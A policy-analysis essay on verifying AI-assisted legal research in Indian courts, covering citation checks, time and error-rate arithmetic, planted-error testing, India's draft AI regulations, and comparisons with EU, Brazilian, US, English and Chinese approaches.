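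AI research can easily be wrong about which rulings bind the court. Williams mentions a New York judge who complained of "jurisdictional slippage", meaning AI-generated filings that ignored the controlling appellate rulings. In India, a trial judge in Surat must follow the Gujarat High Court but may disagree with the Kerala High Court. A research tool that ranks judgments by how closely their wording matches the question may put a Kerala ruling first.

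A clerk can do the first three checks. The judge should do the fourth, because working out what a precedent stands for is part of deciding the case. Whoever does each check should note beside the citation which paragraph they read, so that an appeal court can see what the judge relied on.

A genuine judgment may fail the first check because it is old or no law report published it. The judge can ask the lawyer who cited it for a certified copy. If the case came from an AI tool and nobody can produce a copy, the judge should leave it out, since omitting one authority does little to weaken an order.

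### Missing precedents and badly framed questions

All five precedents in Manas's bail case would pass these checks, but nobody asked for cases in which the accused had gone to the police voluntarily.

A judge can find some omissions by redoing a small part of the work using a different method. Williams's argument that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work is therefore a little too pessimistic.

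A judge can write a better question after reading both sides' submissions. Manas's lawyer would probably have mentioned his visit to the police, and the prosecutor would have mentioned the earlier assault case, so the judge could include both facts. Reading first also helps the judge avoid wrong assumptions in the question. Research that Williams cites found that language models tend to accept false premises instead of correcting them. If the judge asks how courts treat bail for a man "previously convicted of assault", the tool will probably return cases about convicted men, although Manas was acquitted.

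The judge should next search for the opposite answer. If the tool has returned mostly refusals of bail, the judge should ask for cases in which courts granted it on similar facts. The judge should also do at least one search without the tool, because rewording a question doesn't change the tool's library or ranking software. The judge could search an ordinary database by section number, or open the leading judgment and see which later cases discuss it.

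Two separate searches also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

estimated relevant precedents = (found by AI × found by hand) ÷ found by both

Suppose the AI tool finds eight relevant precedents, a clerk finds six by hand, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together the two searches found ten different cases, so about two are probably missing. If only one case had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 48, and the clerk should keep looking. The method is crude with numbers this small, and it tends to underestimate because both searches will find the famous cases, but it is better than assuming that a long list is complete.

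The judge can also send the list of authorities to both lawyers before the hearing and ask what is missing. Each side has a good reason to look for cases that help it, and asking takes almost none of the judge's time. It is also fairer, because a party should have a chance to answer a precedent that the judge found alone. This works badly when a party has no lawyer, so in those cases the judge should always do the opposite search.

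### When checking uses up the time saved

How much time is left after all this? The following example is illustrative. Suppose that researching a legal question by hand takes 120 minutes, an AI tool does it in 10, and the order will cite 10 authorities. The saving is:

saving = 120 − 10 − (10 × minutes per check)

It reaches zero when each check takes 11 minutes. The table divides those minutes among the five checks, using invented but plausible times.

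| Checks done | Minutes per authority | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Existence, name and citation | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Also the quotation | 3 | 40 | 80 |
| Also whether it supports the proposition | 9 | 100 | 20 |
| Also whether it is good law and binding | 11 | 120 | 0 |

Confirming that ten cases are real takes up little of the time AI saves. Reading them takes up most of it, but a judge researching by hand would have to read them too. AI shortens the search for cases but not the reading, so a tool's apparent saving of nearly two hours is real only if that time would have gone on finding the ten cases rather than reading them. If the judge also spends 20 minutes looking for missing precedents, the break-even point falls to 9 minutes of checking per authority, and the fully checked AI research takes longer than the manual research did.

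The easiest way to preserve the time saved is to cite fewer cases. If the result depends on three cases, checking them fully takes 33 minutes and the judge still saves 77 minutes. Few bail orders need ten cases, but it is tempting to include them all when a tool supplies them without effort.

Williams lists several options for a lawyer who finds verification too expensive. Some, such as declining the case, aren't available to a judge. Another is to split the task and use AI only for the parts that are easy to check. For example, a judge could use the tool to find cases, then read the judgments instead of the tool's descriptions of them. This would keep the judge from relying on a wrong description, though the tool could still miss cases.

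### A district judge's working year

Judges have very little time for these checks. The Week's *Only 15 judges per million population in the country* (2025), a report on that year's India Justice Report, gives an average workload of 2,200 cases per district judge. A judge who sits five hours a day for 250 days a year would have about 34 minutes per case for the whole year. Fully checking ten authorities in one case would use up the time available for more than three cases.

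Using the figure of 4,270 cases per judge from Law and Other Things would cut this to about 18 minutes. That figure may be out of date, because it apparently comes from *Decision time*, a study of India's district courts that used data from 2010 to 2018. Either way, the blog's 14 to 17 minutes per case has to cover every hearing in a year, so a judge who takes up a case more than once has even less time for each hearing.

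An average over all cases is a bit misleading, though, because a judge adjourns many cases each day and needs no precedents to do so. The time available for each case the judge finishes is more relevant. Newslaundry's *With more than 20 million cases pending in district courts* (2016) has the only available figure, which is old. It calculated that a district judge cleared 43 cases a month. On the same assumptions about working hours, that is about 145 minutes per finished case, including the hearings, the evidence and the writing. Checking ten authorities at 11 minutes each would take about three-quarters of that time.

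Judges shouldn't be expected to check every authority fully in every case, and most cases don't require it. But if 50 of a judge's orders each year are contested enough to need ten authorities each, checking them fully would take 92 hours, or about 18 sitting days. A court that wants its judges to verify AI research has to set aside that time.

### How many false citations get through

The second illustrative example concerns errors. If each citation has a chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the share of orders with at least one false citation among *n* is:

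1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that an order with ten citations contains at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A check that catches 90% of false citations reduces the error rate per citation to 0.1% and the share of affected orders to about 1%.

| Citations that are false | Affected orders, no check | Affected orders, 90% caught |
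|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.6% |

Careful review cannot make up for a bad tool. If 10% of the tool's citations are false, a checked order is no safer than an unchecked order from a tool with a 1% error rate. The higher error rates are realistic if "false" includes real cases that don't support the proposition, because commercial research tools have often given wrong or unsupported answers in tests.

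Errors are not really independent. All four authorities in *Gummadi Usha Rani* were invented, probably because the tool had found nothing useful and made up the whole list. If false citations always came in groups of four, a 1% error rate would affect only about 2.5% of orders. The false citations would also be easier to catch, since a clerk who found one would distrust the others.

By the simple calculation, the judge with 50 contested orders a year would issue nearly five with a false citation if nobody checks, and one every two years if somebody does. India has 21,285 judges, according to The Week. If all of them worked this way, more than 10,000 orders a year would contain a false citation even with checking. If those citations were invented precedents, the July ruling would require a higher court to set aside all of those orders.

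Finding false citations is also tedious. At a 1% error rate, ten of 1,000 citations are false. A clerk who spends three minutes checking each citation's existence, name and quotation needs 50 hours to check them all. If the clerk catches nine of the ten, that is more than five hours for each false citation found. People understandably stop looking, and courts should give this kind of work to a computer.

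### Measured savings

No Indian court appears to have published a measurement of how much time AI saves its judges after subtracting the time spent checking the AI's work. Chief Justice Surya Kant's remark that AI was adding work is his impression as a judge.

The evidence from elsewhere is not much better. The law students and the *JudgmentLens* readers who worked faster with AI were not judges. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working. Williams also discusses the "verification-value paradox", the argument that AI's efficiency makes careful manual checking more important, so the net gain is often negligible.

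The paradox probably applies more to research than to transcription. An officer who checks a transcript against a recording does not have to find and read ten other documents, and without AI a stenographer would have to type every word. Courts that want an early, believable time saving should look for it in transcription.

Even if AI saves judges time, cases might not end sooner. *Decision time* found that the slowest district courts to decide cases had a lower workload per judge than the quickest. Slow courts may have harder cases, and the study did find that the type of court and the nature of its cases mattered, so extra time might still help judges. But an hour saved on research may be lost when a witness doesn't appear. Courts should therefore measure both the minutes judges spend on an order, including checks, and the number of days until the case ends.

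### Making review more than a signature

Courts can arrange the work so that careful review is easier than careless approval. Researchers have rarely tested these arrangements on judges, so most of the evidence is indirect.

The best candidate is an automatic citation check. Law and Other Things proposes building one into the eCourts filing system, which 5,187 court establishments were using by September 2025. The software would look up each cited case and search the judgment for the quoted passage. If a filing failed the check, the system would still accept it but would warn the judge before the hearing. None of this requires a language model, so the check could not add fabricated material of its own.

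This proposal would deal with much of the problem at very little cost, but it covers only lawyers' filings. The invented cases in *Gummadi Usha Rani* came from the judge's own tool, and those in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* apparently came from the tribunal's research. The court should also run the same software on its draft orders before anyone signs them. This check could have flagged all ten false authorities in those two cases.

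The software will also raise false alarms. An English judgment quoted in Hindi won't match the original, and a badly scanned judgment may match nothing. Programmers could make the software accept near matches, but then a passage with a missing "not" would pass. Showing the judge the two texts side by side would be safer. The software should also label the result "text found" instead of "verified", because a judge who sees "verified" may forget that nobody has checked what the case means.

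**Links to an official database** make it easier to check the meaning. Each proposition in a research note should link to the supporting paragraph on the court's own website, where readers can see the rest of the judgment. Chen and colleagues built *JudgmentLens*, which has such links, after interviews in which readers struggled to tell whether an AI explanation was reliable. In a smaller, exploratory test, they gave people a PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek, and found that users had to do most of the source checking themselves. These results support links as a convenience, but the experiment did not measure whether readers with links catch more errors.

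A judge can also write down a **tentative view before seeing the AI's answer**. Two lines are enough to state the likely result and the fact that matters most. Research on anchoring, such as the experiment with loaded dice, supports this. The written view gives the judge something to compare with the AI's answer. But people defend their first opinions, so a judge who leans towards refusing bail may treat four refusals as confirmation. That is another reason to search for the opposite answer every time. The court's software could hold back the AI's recommendation until the judge has typed the two lines.

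A second reader helps only if they don't rely on the first reader's work, so they should receive the proposition and the citation but not the first reader's ticks. The filing system should block publication of an order until the second reader has recorded the check, because a check that people can skip when rushed will fail when it is most needed, as Judges Neals and Wingate found. This would be hard for Indian district courts, where a judge usually has no law clerk. They could use second readers only for orders that affect someone's liberty and a random one in twenty of the rest.

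**Planting errors** is the most promising way to find out whether these checks work. Many airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and count how many of the fakes they catch. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs to test AI models, and a court could use the same method to test the people who check its AI research.

At a 1% error rate, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 genuine citations to encounter 30 false ones. By planting errors, the court can present 30 in an afternoon. If the reviewer catches 27, the estimated catch rate is 90%, although the true rate could be between about 73% and 98%. Pooling results across a district would give a much more precise estimate and be easier on individual reviewers.

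Courts must not plant errors in live cases, because a judge who missed one would base a real order on an invented precedent. The test should use closed files instead.

With **logs** of what the tool returned, what the judge kept and what changed before signing, courts could answer questions that they now cannot. The Andhra Pradesh High Court had to rely on the trial judge's memory, and nobody has established how six false authorities got into the insolvency order. Williams writes that New York's court system keeps the prompts that judges and staff type into AI tools as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure. According to Law and Other Things, India's LegRAA already keeps records of its recommendations.

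Judges will dislike having their searches logged, and with good reason. A list of a judge's questions shows how the judge was thinking, and regulation 20(1)(i) forbids any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of deliberations. Regulation 20(1)(g) also forbids using AI to monitor judicial officers continuously, unless a law specifically allows it. A plain record of searches probably breaches neither rule, but AI software that scored each judge's carefulness from those records probably would be a breach. Heavy monitoring might drive judges to use chatbots on their phones, where the court would have no log. A reasonable compromise is to seal the questions, let auditors sample them, and give the parties the list of authorities that the tool returned.

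Logs need careful interpretation too. Williams notes that a high acceptance rate on first review may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. A judge who accepts 98% of a tool's suggestions might be doing an excellent job, and only the planted errors would distinguish that judge from one who accepts everything.

All of these arrangements need **protected time**. Having software do the first three checks would save the judge with 50 contested orders about 25 hours a year, but the reading would still take about 67 hours. A High Court could lower the number of cases a district judge must finish each month when using AI research, or it could hire research assistants. If it does neither, the judge will do only the checks there is time for. This recommendation is based on arithmetic rather than experiments, because nobody seems to have tested whether judges with more time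 catch more AI errors.

### Reasonable care and the written waiver

The Supreme Court of India's draft lists citation verification among the permitted uses of AI, but it does not require an automatic check or any of the other arrangements. Regulation 8(3) imposes only a general duty to take reasonable care. A flexible standard makes some sense, since a hearing notice and a murder trial need different checks. But a judge could not tell from the regulation whether reasonable care means looking up a case or reading it.

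Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, an American case in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the task needed. That may be too generous to the lawyer, who could have ignored a detailed policy just as easily. But a supervisor can at least ask whether someone followed a list of five checks, while an instruction to "verify the output" includes no specific steps to ask about.

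The drafters could define reasonable care for research as a short set of checks. Someone would confirm that every authority in an order exists and is named and quoted accurately. The judge would read the relevant passage of every authority on which the result depends and confirm that it is still good law. If someone's liberty is at stake, the judge would also search for contrary authority.

The waiver, which lets an officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing, is a bigger problem because the officer who would have to spend time on the check also decides whether to skip it. The regulation doesn't require anyone to review the reasons or tell the parties about them. It also doesn't limit which reasons count, so an officer could skip verification every day by writing "heavy workload".

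A waiver also has little benefit for the judge who uses it. If the research contains an invented precedent, regulation 8(1) still makes the judge exclusively accountable, and the July ruling still requires a higher court to set the order aside. The judge saves some time, while the parties unknowingly bear the risk of having to start again.

National Law University, Jodhpur wants the Court to delete the waiver and allow officers to skip verification only for clerical tasks that the AI Secretariat has certified in advance. It argues that overburdened officers would use the waiver to avoid checks, and that the waiver contradicts the Supreme Court's own warning about unverified precedents. According to the university, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal had to recall an order in a ₹669 crore dispute in December 2024 because the order relied on fictitious judgments from ChatGPT.

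Deleting the waiver would change very little, because other parts of the draft may already exclude most waivers. Uses with higher risks to liberty or legal rights need a human in the loop, which by definition includes mandatory verification. A judge therefore probably couldn't waive the check on research for a bail order, and arguably not for a serious property dispute either. The waiver would then apply only to low-risk work, much of which is administrative, and the draft already separately exempts certified administrative tools.

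The best argument for letting judges sometimes waive verification is urgency. Suppose a family asks a judge at nine in the evening to stop a demolition planned for the next morning. The only proof of ownership is in Tamil, which the judge can't read, and no translator is available. It would be absurd to let the house be demolished because nobody could verify the machine translation, but the judge can postpone verification instead of waiving it. The judge could halt the demolition for two days, tell both sides that the translation is unchecked, and have a translator check it in the meantime. There is even less reason to waive verification for legal research, because a judge in a hurry can leave out a precedent that nobody has had time to read.

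### Discretion and training

Regulation 40 requires an officer who accepts, modifies or rejects an AI output to use "independent professional judgment", but it doesn't require reasons for any of the three choices. Not requiring reasons for rejections is sensible, because if officers had to explain rejections but not acceptances, accepting would be easier, particularly late in the day.

Accepting AI output without explanation is harder to defend when the output affects a party's rights. The university recommends requiring any order that relies on AI output to show that the judge independently considered the law and the facts. Such a general requirement would probably lead judges to paste a standard sentence into every order. A paragraph reference for each authority would be better evidence, because someone has to open the judgment to find it. Courts should also avoid setting a target for overrides.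 A judge who has to reject 5% of a tool's suggestions can meet the target by rejecting good ones, and the research on bail decisions suggests many judges already reject good suggestions.

Under regulation 49, all judges, lawyers and court staff who have to use AI systems must receive regular, structured training that accounts for India's many languages. Topics include the tools' limits, hallucinations, data protection and how to report an incident. The regulation does not set a minimum number of hours, require a test or give anyone time off to attend. It also does not require training before first use, so a judge could use a tool for months before being trained. Training that late would not have helped the judge in Vijayawada, who got into trouble the first time she used an AI tool.

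Training may also achieve less than courts hope. Williams observes that institutions like it because it is cheap, is easy to expand and lets them show that they are dealing with a problem. The court in *Withers* ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI, but the lawyer's firm already had a verification policy, so the lawyer presumably knew that AI output needed checking. Judges can learn from a lecture on hallucinations that false citations exist, but they get little practice at finding one among a hundred genuine ones.

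A better course would give each judge a closed file and a research note with several planted faults, including a real case with an invented paragraph, an overruled judgment and a missing precedent. The trainer would record how many faults the judge found, teach the five checks and the opposite search, and then repeat the exercise with another file. Regulation 51 requires each AI Committee to review the "adequacy and effectiveness" of training at least once every two years, and the committee could use the before-and-after scores in that review. Because the tools change every few months, a High Court should repeat the exercise whenever it replaces the model behind its research tool, rather than wait for the two-year review.

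## Whether India's approach would work in other legal systems

No High Court has to run such exercises, or follow the Draft Regulations at all, until its own Chief Justice sets a starting date. The rules might therefore work differently in Gujarat than in Kerala, and the differences might be greater in countries such as Brazil or England.

### Whether the rules would be the same across India

Regulation 1(2) of the Supreme Court of India's draft allows provisions to take effect on different dates, so a High Court could start with the presumption in favour of AI and leave the yearly audits for later.

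Once the rules take effect, regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax or modify most of them for a particular court, AI system or set of circumstances, with written reasons. A relaxation cannot change the prohibitions in regulation 20 or violate the general principles in Chapter II, which include the duty to take reasonable care in verifying AI output, so that duty would still apply. But the impact assessment, the AI Register, the incident database and the duty to tell parties about AI use all come after Chapter II, and a Chief Justice could relax any of them. The court would have up to two weeks after making a change to tell the Apex Body.

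Mishra and colleagues worry that a Chief Justice could also lift the ban on predicting the outcome of disputes, because the ban is in regulation 16, not regulation 20. This seems mistaken, since regulation 16 is one of the Chapter II principles. Moving the ban to regulation 20, as they suggest, would still remove the doubt.

The Supreme Court may also lack the power to bind the High Courts in this way. Under Article 141 of the Constitution, they must follow its rulings on the law, but Dave points out that no provision makes a High Court answerable to the Supreme Court for its administration. Article 145 lets the Supreme Court make rules only for its own practice and procedure, and only with the President's approval. Dave also cites *P. Ramachandra Rao* (2002), in which seven Supreme Court judges held that the Court had improperly legislated when it set deadlines for criminal trials. If the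 Court could not set those deadlines, a code with its own committees, budgets and property rules looks vulnerable too.

Mishra and colleagues propose a lawful alternative in which the Supreme Court would make rules for itself and offer the High Courts a model text, as its e-Committee did for live-streaming hearings. Singla (2026), in *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, cites live-streaming as a cautionary example. The Supreme Court allowed it in 2018, yet several High Courts still do not permit it, and others offer it only to the litigants in selected courts. A model text would solve the legal problem but would probably not produce uniform rules.

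Even enthusiastic High Courts would leave gaps. If each of the 25 had a 90% chance of starting the rules within two years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is:

0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%

High Courts keep making their own rules. In June 2026, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh issued directions warning its judges against unverified AI research (Verma, 2026, *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*). Lawyers also interpret the existing policies differently. Mehta and Nayak call Gujarat's policy markedly cautious, while Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes it as emphasizing efficiency and barely covering criminal cases. Gujarat's bans on using AI to write judgments or sort evidence fit Mehta and Nayak's description much better.

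It is unclear whether Gujarat could keep those bans under the national rules. Regulation 33 lets a High Court add directions consistent with the national minimum standards, and a stricter rule is arguably consistent with a minimum. But under regulation 16, any restriction on AI must go no further than the concern requires. A supplier could argue that banning AI-written judgments even after a judge has reviewed them goes too far. The drafters should state explicitly that a High Court may set stricter rules.

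### What other courts have adopted

Dave lists several softer foreign texts, such as Singapore's guide for court users and a New South Wales practice note, and finds that only India's would be a binding national code imposed by judges from the top. This is true of the texts listed, but they don't include Brazil's. In March 2025 its National Council of Justice, a body with a majority of judges that oversees court administration, adopted Resolution 615/2025. The resolution binds every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court, which the Council does not supervise.

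Judges in England and Wales have the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated 8 October 2025. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) dates it 31 October, presumably the day it was published. The US federal courts have had interim guidance since 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes this guidance as general, non-technical suggestions, and the government technology news site FedScoop reports that it allows judges and staff to use AI while the courts work on something more permanent.

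The table compares these texts with four others.

| Text | Binding? | Main difference from India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, but most duties for court tools start in December 2027 | Puts duties on the maker of the tool as well as the court |
| England and Wales, judicial guidance (2025) | No | Warns judges against using AI for legal research |
| US federal interim guidance (2025) | No | Leaves most choices to each court; risk scores remain in use |
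| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Yes, since July 2025 | Lets judges decide whether to mention AI help with drafting |
| Colombia, Constitutional Court judgment T-323 of 2024 | Yes, as precedent | Sets principles through a decided case |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | Yes, as a policy for lower courts | Supports software that warns when a judgment departs from similar cases |
| UNESCO guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) | No | Offers advice for any country to adapt |

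These legal systems all leave the decision with a human, but they differ over which tools need close supervision. India and the European Union differ the most.

### India and Europe worry about different tools

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, which carries extra duties. In courts, this class includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case (European Union, 2024). The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of tools inside and outside the class.

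| Tool | European Union | India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | Outside the class | A designated officer certifies each transcript |
| Searching judgments by keyword or area of law | Outside or exempt | Reasonable care |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | Reasonable care |
| Picking out the key arguments in a transcript | May be high-risk | Reasonable care |
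| Drafting a judgment | High-risk | Separate approval; advisory only |
| Checking a judge's draft against the file for missed facts | Exempt | Not listed; separate approval |

The two systems have nearly opposite priorities: the EU is strictest about tools that come close to the judge's reasoning, while India is strictest about transcripts and translations, which an officer can check against an original. Both approaches leave gaps. If software drops the "not" from the statement that Manas has not missed a court date, he may stay in jail, but the AI Act would put no high-risk duties on that software. The Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but it excludes transcription tools from the high-risk category because transcription does not interpret facts or law. The four bail refusals that misled the judge in Manas's case would have come from a tool that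 is high-risk in the EU but needs only reasonable care in India.

The last row of the table deserves more attention from India's drafters. A tool that compares the judge's draft order with the file could point out that the order does not mention Manas going to the police. The Commission would exempt such a tool as long as it does not assess credibility or suggest how to answer the question it raises. The judge would use it after forming a view, so it is less likely to influence the result than a summary. The judge would still have to remember that the tool can miss things too.

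India and the EU also treat human review differently. Under the Draft Regulations, having a human in the loop makes AI advice on a judgment lawful. In the EU, human involvement doesn't affect whether a tool is classed as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines. It is one of the duties that apply once a tool is in that class. The EU's approach is better because it doesn't assume that review works.

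Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires the maker to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, and Article 26 requires the system's users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. India's draft has no equivalent of the accuracy declaration and never mentions automation bias.

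On paper, Europe has filled two of the largest gaps in India's draft. But people who are aware of automation bias can still succumb to it, and Gultekin-Várkonyi warns that the Act's guarantees of explanation and oversight may remain largely formal if users over-rely on the tools. Nobody can check this yet because the duties, originally planned for 2 August 2026, have been postponed to 2 December 2027 by an amendment that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to July 2026. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) has a separate entry for systems meant for public authorities. Under Article 111(2), courts with tools already in service may have until August 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can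 interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Six parts and what each depends on

A country can adopt only some parts of India's approach. The table divides the approach into six parts and gives the condition each depends on.

| Part | What it depends on | Where that holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI only assists the judge | Judges can reject its advice without penalty | Most independent judiciaries; doubtful in China |
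| Ban on risk scoring | Courts do not already rely on scores | India and Brazil; not the United States |
| Central standards with High Court committees | A judicial body can bind every court and controls its technology | Brazil and New York; doubtful in India |
| Presumption in favour of AI | Shortage of judges' time causes the backlog, and AI saves time after checking | Unproven; most plausible in India and Brazil |
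| Verification by a named officer | Staff with the time, languages and sources to check | US federal courts; rarely Indian district courts |
| Setting aside tainted decisions | Judgments rest on precedent, and appeals are quick | England and the United States more than India |

India itself fails to meet several of these conditions, so other countries may find that some parts work better for them than for India.

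### The assistive principle and the freedom to disagree

Almost every legal system could adopt the principle that AI only assists, because it doesn't change who decides. China's Supreme People's Court adopted it in a 2022 opinion, under which AI may not replace judges, its output is for reference only and judges bear the responsibility. The opinion also gives users the right to refuse AI assistance and to stop using it at any time, which is clearer than anything in India's draft.

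But the same opinion supports software that warns when a judgment departs from the results of similar cases. A warning could help a judge who has overlooked something. However, if the judge's superiors also see it, disagreeing with the software becomes a career risk, which greatly weakens the right to disagree. The principle therefore depends on how a judiciary treats judges who disagree, and a rule about AI can't settle that.

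Regulation 19 of India's draft permits AI tools for "court performance assessment", and Mishra and colleagues fear that courts could use them to profile individual judges. They want the rule to cover only institutional matters, such as the number of pending cases. The draft's ban on continuous monitoring would help, but it exempts monitoring that a law authorises.

### The ban on risk scoring

A ban on risk scores changes little in a country whose courts do not use them, as in India. Brazil's resolution already has a similar ban, which bars courts from supporting decisions with AI that rates people's traits or behaviour to predict crimes or reoffending.

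The same ban would disrupt courts in the United States. Federal pretrial officers score the risk that defendants pose. In 2017, New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a system that uses the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the Wisconsin trial. If New Jersey banned the tool, its judges would have to predict defendants' behaviour unaided or go back to relying on cash bail, and neither is obviously fairer to poor defendants.

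American courts have instead tried to limit how much a score counts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Supreme Court Observer notes that such tools have caused a long debate over bias and transparency, which India's draft avoids by excluding them altogether. The AI Act falls between these approaches, banning predictions that a person will commit a crime only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows this ban much as it narrows India's ban on automated judgments.

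A country that copies India's ban should also define it better. India's draft leaves unclear whether the ban covers simple scoring tools such as the Public Safety Assessment, which a clerk can work out by hand. It defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions, which a fixed points table does not do, but its examples include "algorithms" of any kind. Banning the software but allowing the same calculation on paper would make little sense. The definition would matter in England and Wales, where probation officers use statistical reoffending scores to prepare reports for sentencing judges.

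### Who runs the courts and buys the technology

Central standards need a body with power over every court. Brazil's constitution gives the National Council of Justice that power by letting it regulate the courts' administration, so Dave's question does not arise there. New York has a single court system, and its interim AI policy covers all the system's functions and devices, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025).

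California's compromise would suit India's constitution better than the current draft. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) proposed a statewide rule and a separate standard, both effective from 1 September 2025. As Dave explains, courts that allow generative AI must adopt their own policies. The Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) says that courts need not adopt the available model policy and may prohibit generative AI entirely. The model policy covers all work by court staff, but covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. A High Court would find it much harder to object to a rule requiring it to have a policy than to one that dictated the policy's contents.

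Committees of judges like India's would have less power in countries where the government runs the courts. In England and Wales, an agency of the Ministry of Justice provides the courts' buildings, staff and computers. In Germany, that job falls mostly to the justice ministries of the 16 states. In either country, a committee of judges could refuse to use a tool, but a ministry would sign the contract and control the right to inspect the software. This is a problem because the government is also a party to court cases. Singla notes that the government is the largest litigant in India. Countries like these would need a law giving judges a veto over court AI before the Indian model could protect judges' independence.

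The draft's contract terms depend on bargaining power. India can ask for complete documentation of a model's training data because it has more than 20,000 judges to offer as users. But Singla expects companies to struggle because they may need 26 approvals, one from the Supreme Court and one from each High Court. Singla also thinks many could be put off by regulation 46(9), which would give the court either ownership of any tool built with court data or a permanent free licence to use it. Dave objects that only a legislature can decide who owns such tools.

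A country with 200 judges could not impose terms like these, and even rich courts buy off-the-shelf products. The April 2025 version of the English guidance pointed judges to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. Microsoft is unlikely to hand over its training records for a few thousand judges.

The AI Act deals with this problem better because it places the duties on the maker, so courts don't have to negotiate for them. Small countries outside the EU may benefit too. A company that has to document a court tool's accuracy for France can give Kenya the same document at almost no extra cost, so a small judiciary should ask for it.

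### The presumption in favour of AI

The drafters favour AI because of India's backlog, and Brazil's is even larger, at around 80 million pending cases. Brazil has roughly 18,000 judges, so each has more than 4,000 pending cases, compared with about 2,500 in India. If India's presumption makes sense in any other country, it should make sense in Brazil.

India's approach makes less sense where judges' research time is not the main cause of delay. England's Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had close to 80,000 open cases in late 2025. Hearing them requires courtrooms, lawyers and juries, which faster research does not provide. India may have some of the same problem, because cases there are also delayed when witnesses fail to appear.

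No other text in the comparison table directs every court to look for chances to use AI in this way. China's opinion comes closest, with targets for building AI into the courts by 2025 and 2030, but it also includes a right to refuse AI. Mishra and colleagues point to the Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems, whose principle of "user control" rules out a prescriptive approach and leaves users in charge of their choices. It would be odd for Indian judges to have a weaker right to decline AI than Chinese judges, so the drafters should copy China's clause.

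### Staff, languages and databases

Verification by a named officer works only if the officer can do it. US federal judges have law clerks, and Brazilian judges usually have legal advisers who prepare drafts. An Indian district judge usually has neither, so the named officer is often the judge. Extra staff don't guarantee proper verification, as the withdrawn American orders showed, but without them the rule mostly adds another duty to the judge's already full day.

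The number of languages multiplies the work. NLU Jodhpur puts the languages that SUVAS handles at 19, each paired with English. That makes 38 directions of translation to test, or 11,400 passages at 300 per direction. If it also wanted to translate directly between any two of the 20 languages, it would need to test:

20 × 19 = 380 directions, or 114,000 passages

A court that works in one language avoids most of this, except when it handles foreign documents or witnesses. The EU's Court of Justice works with 24 languages, but it employs lawyers who specialise in translation. A multilingual country with few trained translators would do better to approve AI translation one language at a time, starting with languages where it can find people to check the output.

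Officers also need public records of judgments to check AI-generated citations against. An Indian officer can look up a Supreme Court judgment free of charge. In a country without a complete public database, an officer who can't find a case can't tell whether software invented it or nobody published it. The English approach would be safer there. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's summary, reports that the English guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administrative tasks but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

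That advice also has a weakness, because the summary did Manas the most harm. Gujarat's rule that the officer must read the original before relying on a summary addresses this weakness. A court could combine the two by keeping AI out of legal research until a reliable database is available, and by requiring a full reading of any file that AI summarises.

### Setting aside tainted decisions

India's rule that one invented precedent voids a judgment makes most sense where judgments rest on precedent. In England, an earlier ruling from a higher court can decide a case, so inventing one is close to inventing the law. French judgments have traditionally rested on the codes and cited few or no earlier cases. An invented case would matter less there than in England, but an invented article of the civil code would be serious. India's rule does not mention invented statutes, so a French version would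 have to start with them.

The usual division between common-law and civil-law countries is only a rough guide, though. Brazil has codes too, but its 2015 code of civil procedure requires judges to follow several kinds of precedent. China's judges must search for similar cases in some disputes, so courts in both countries have reason to worry about invented cases.

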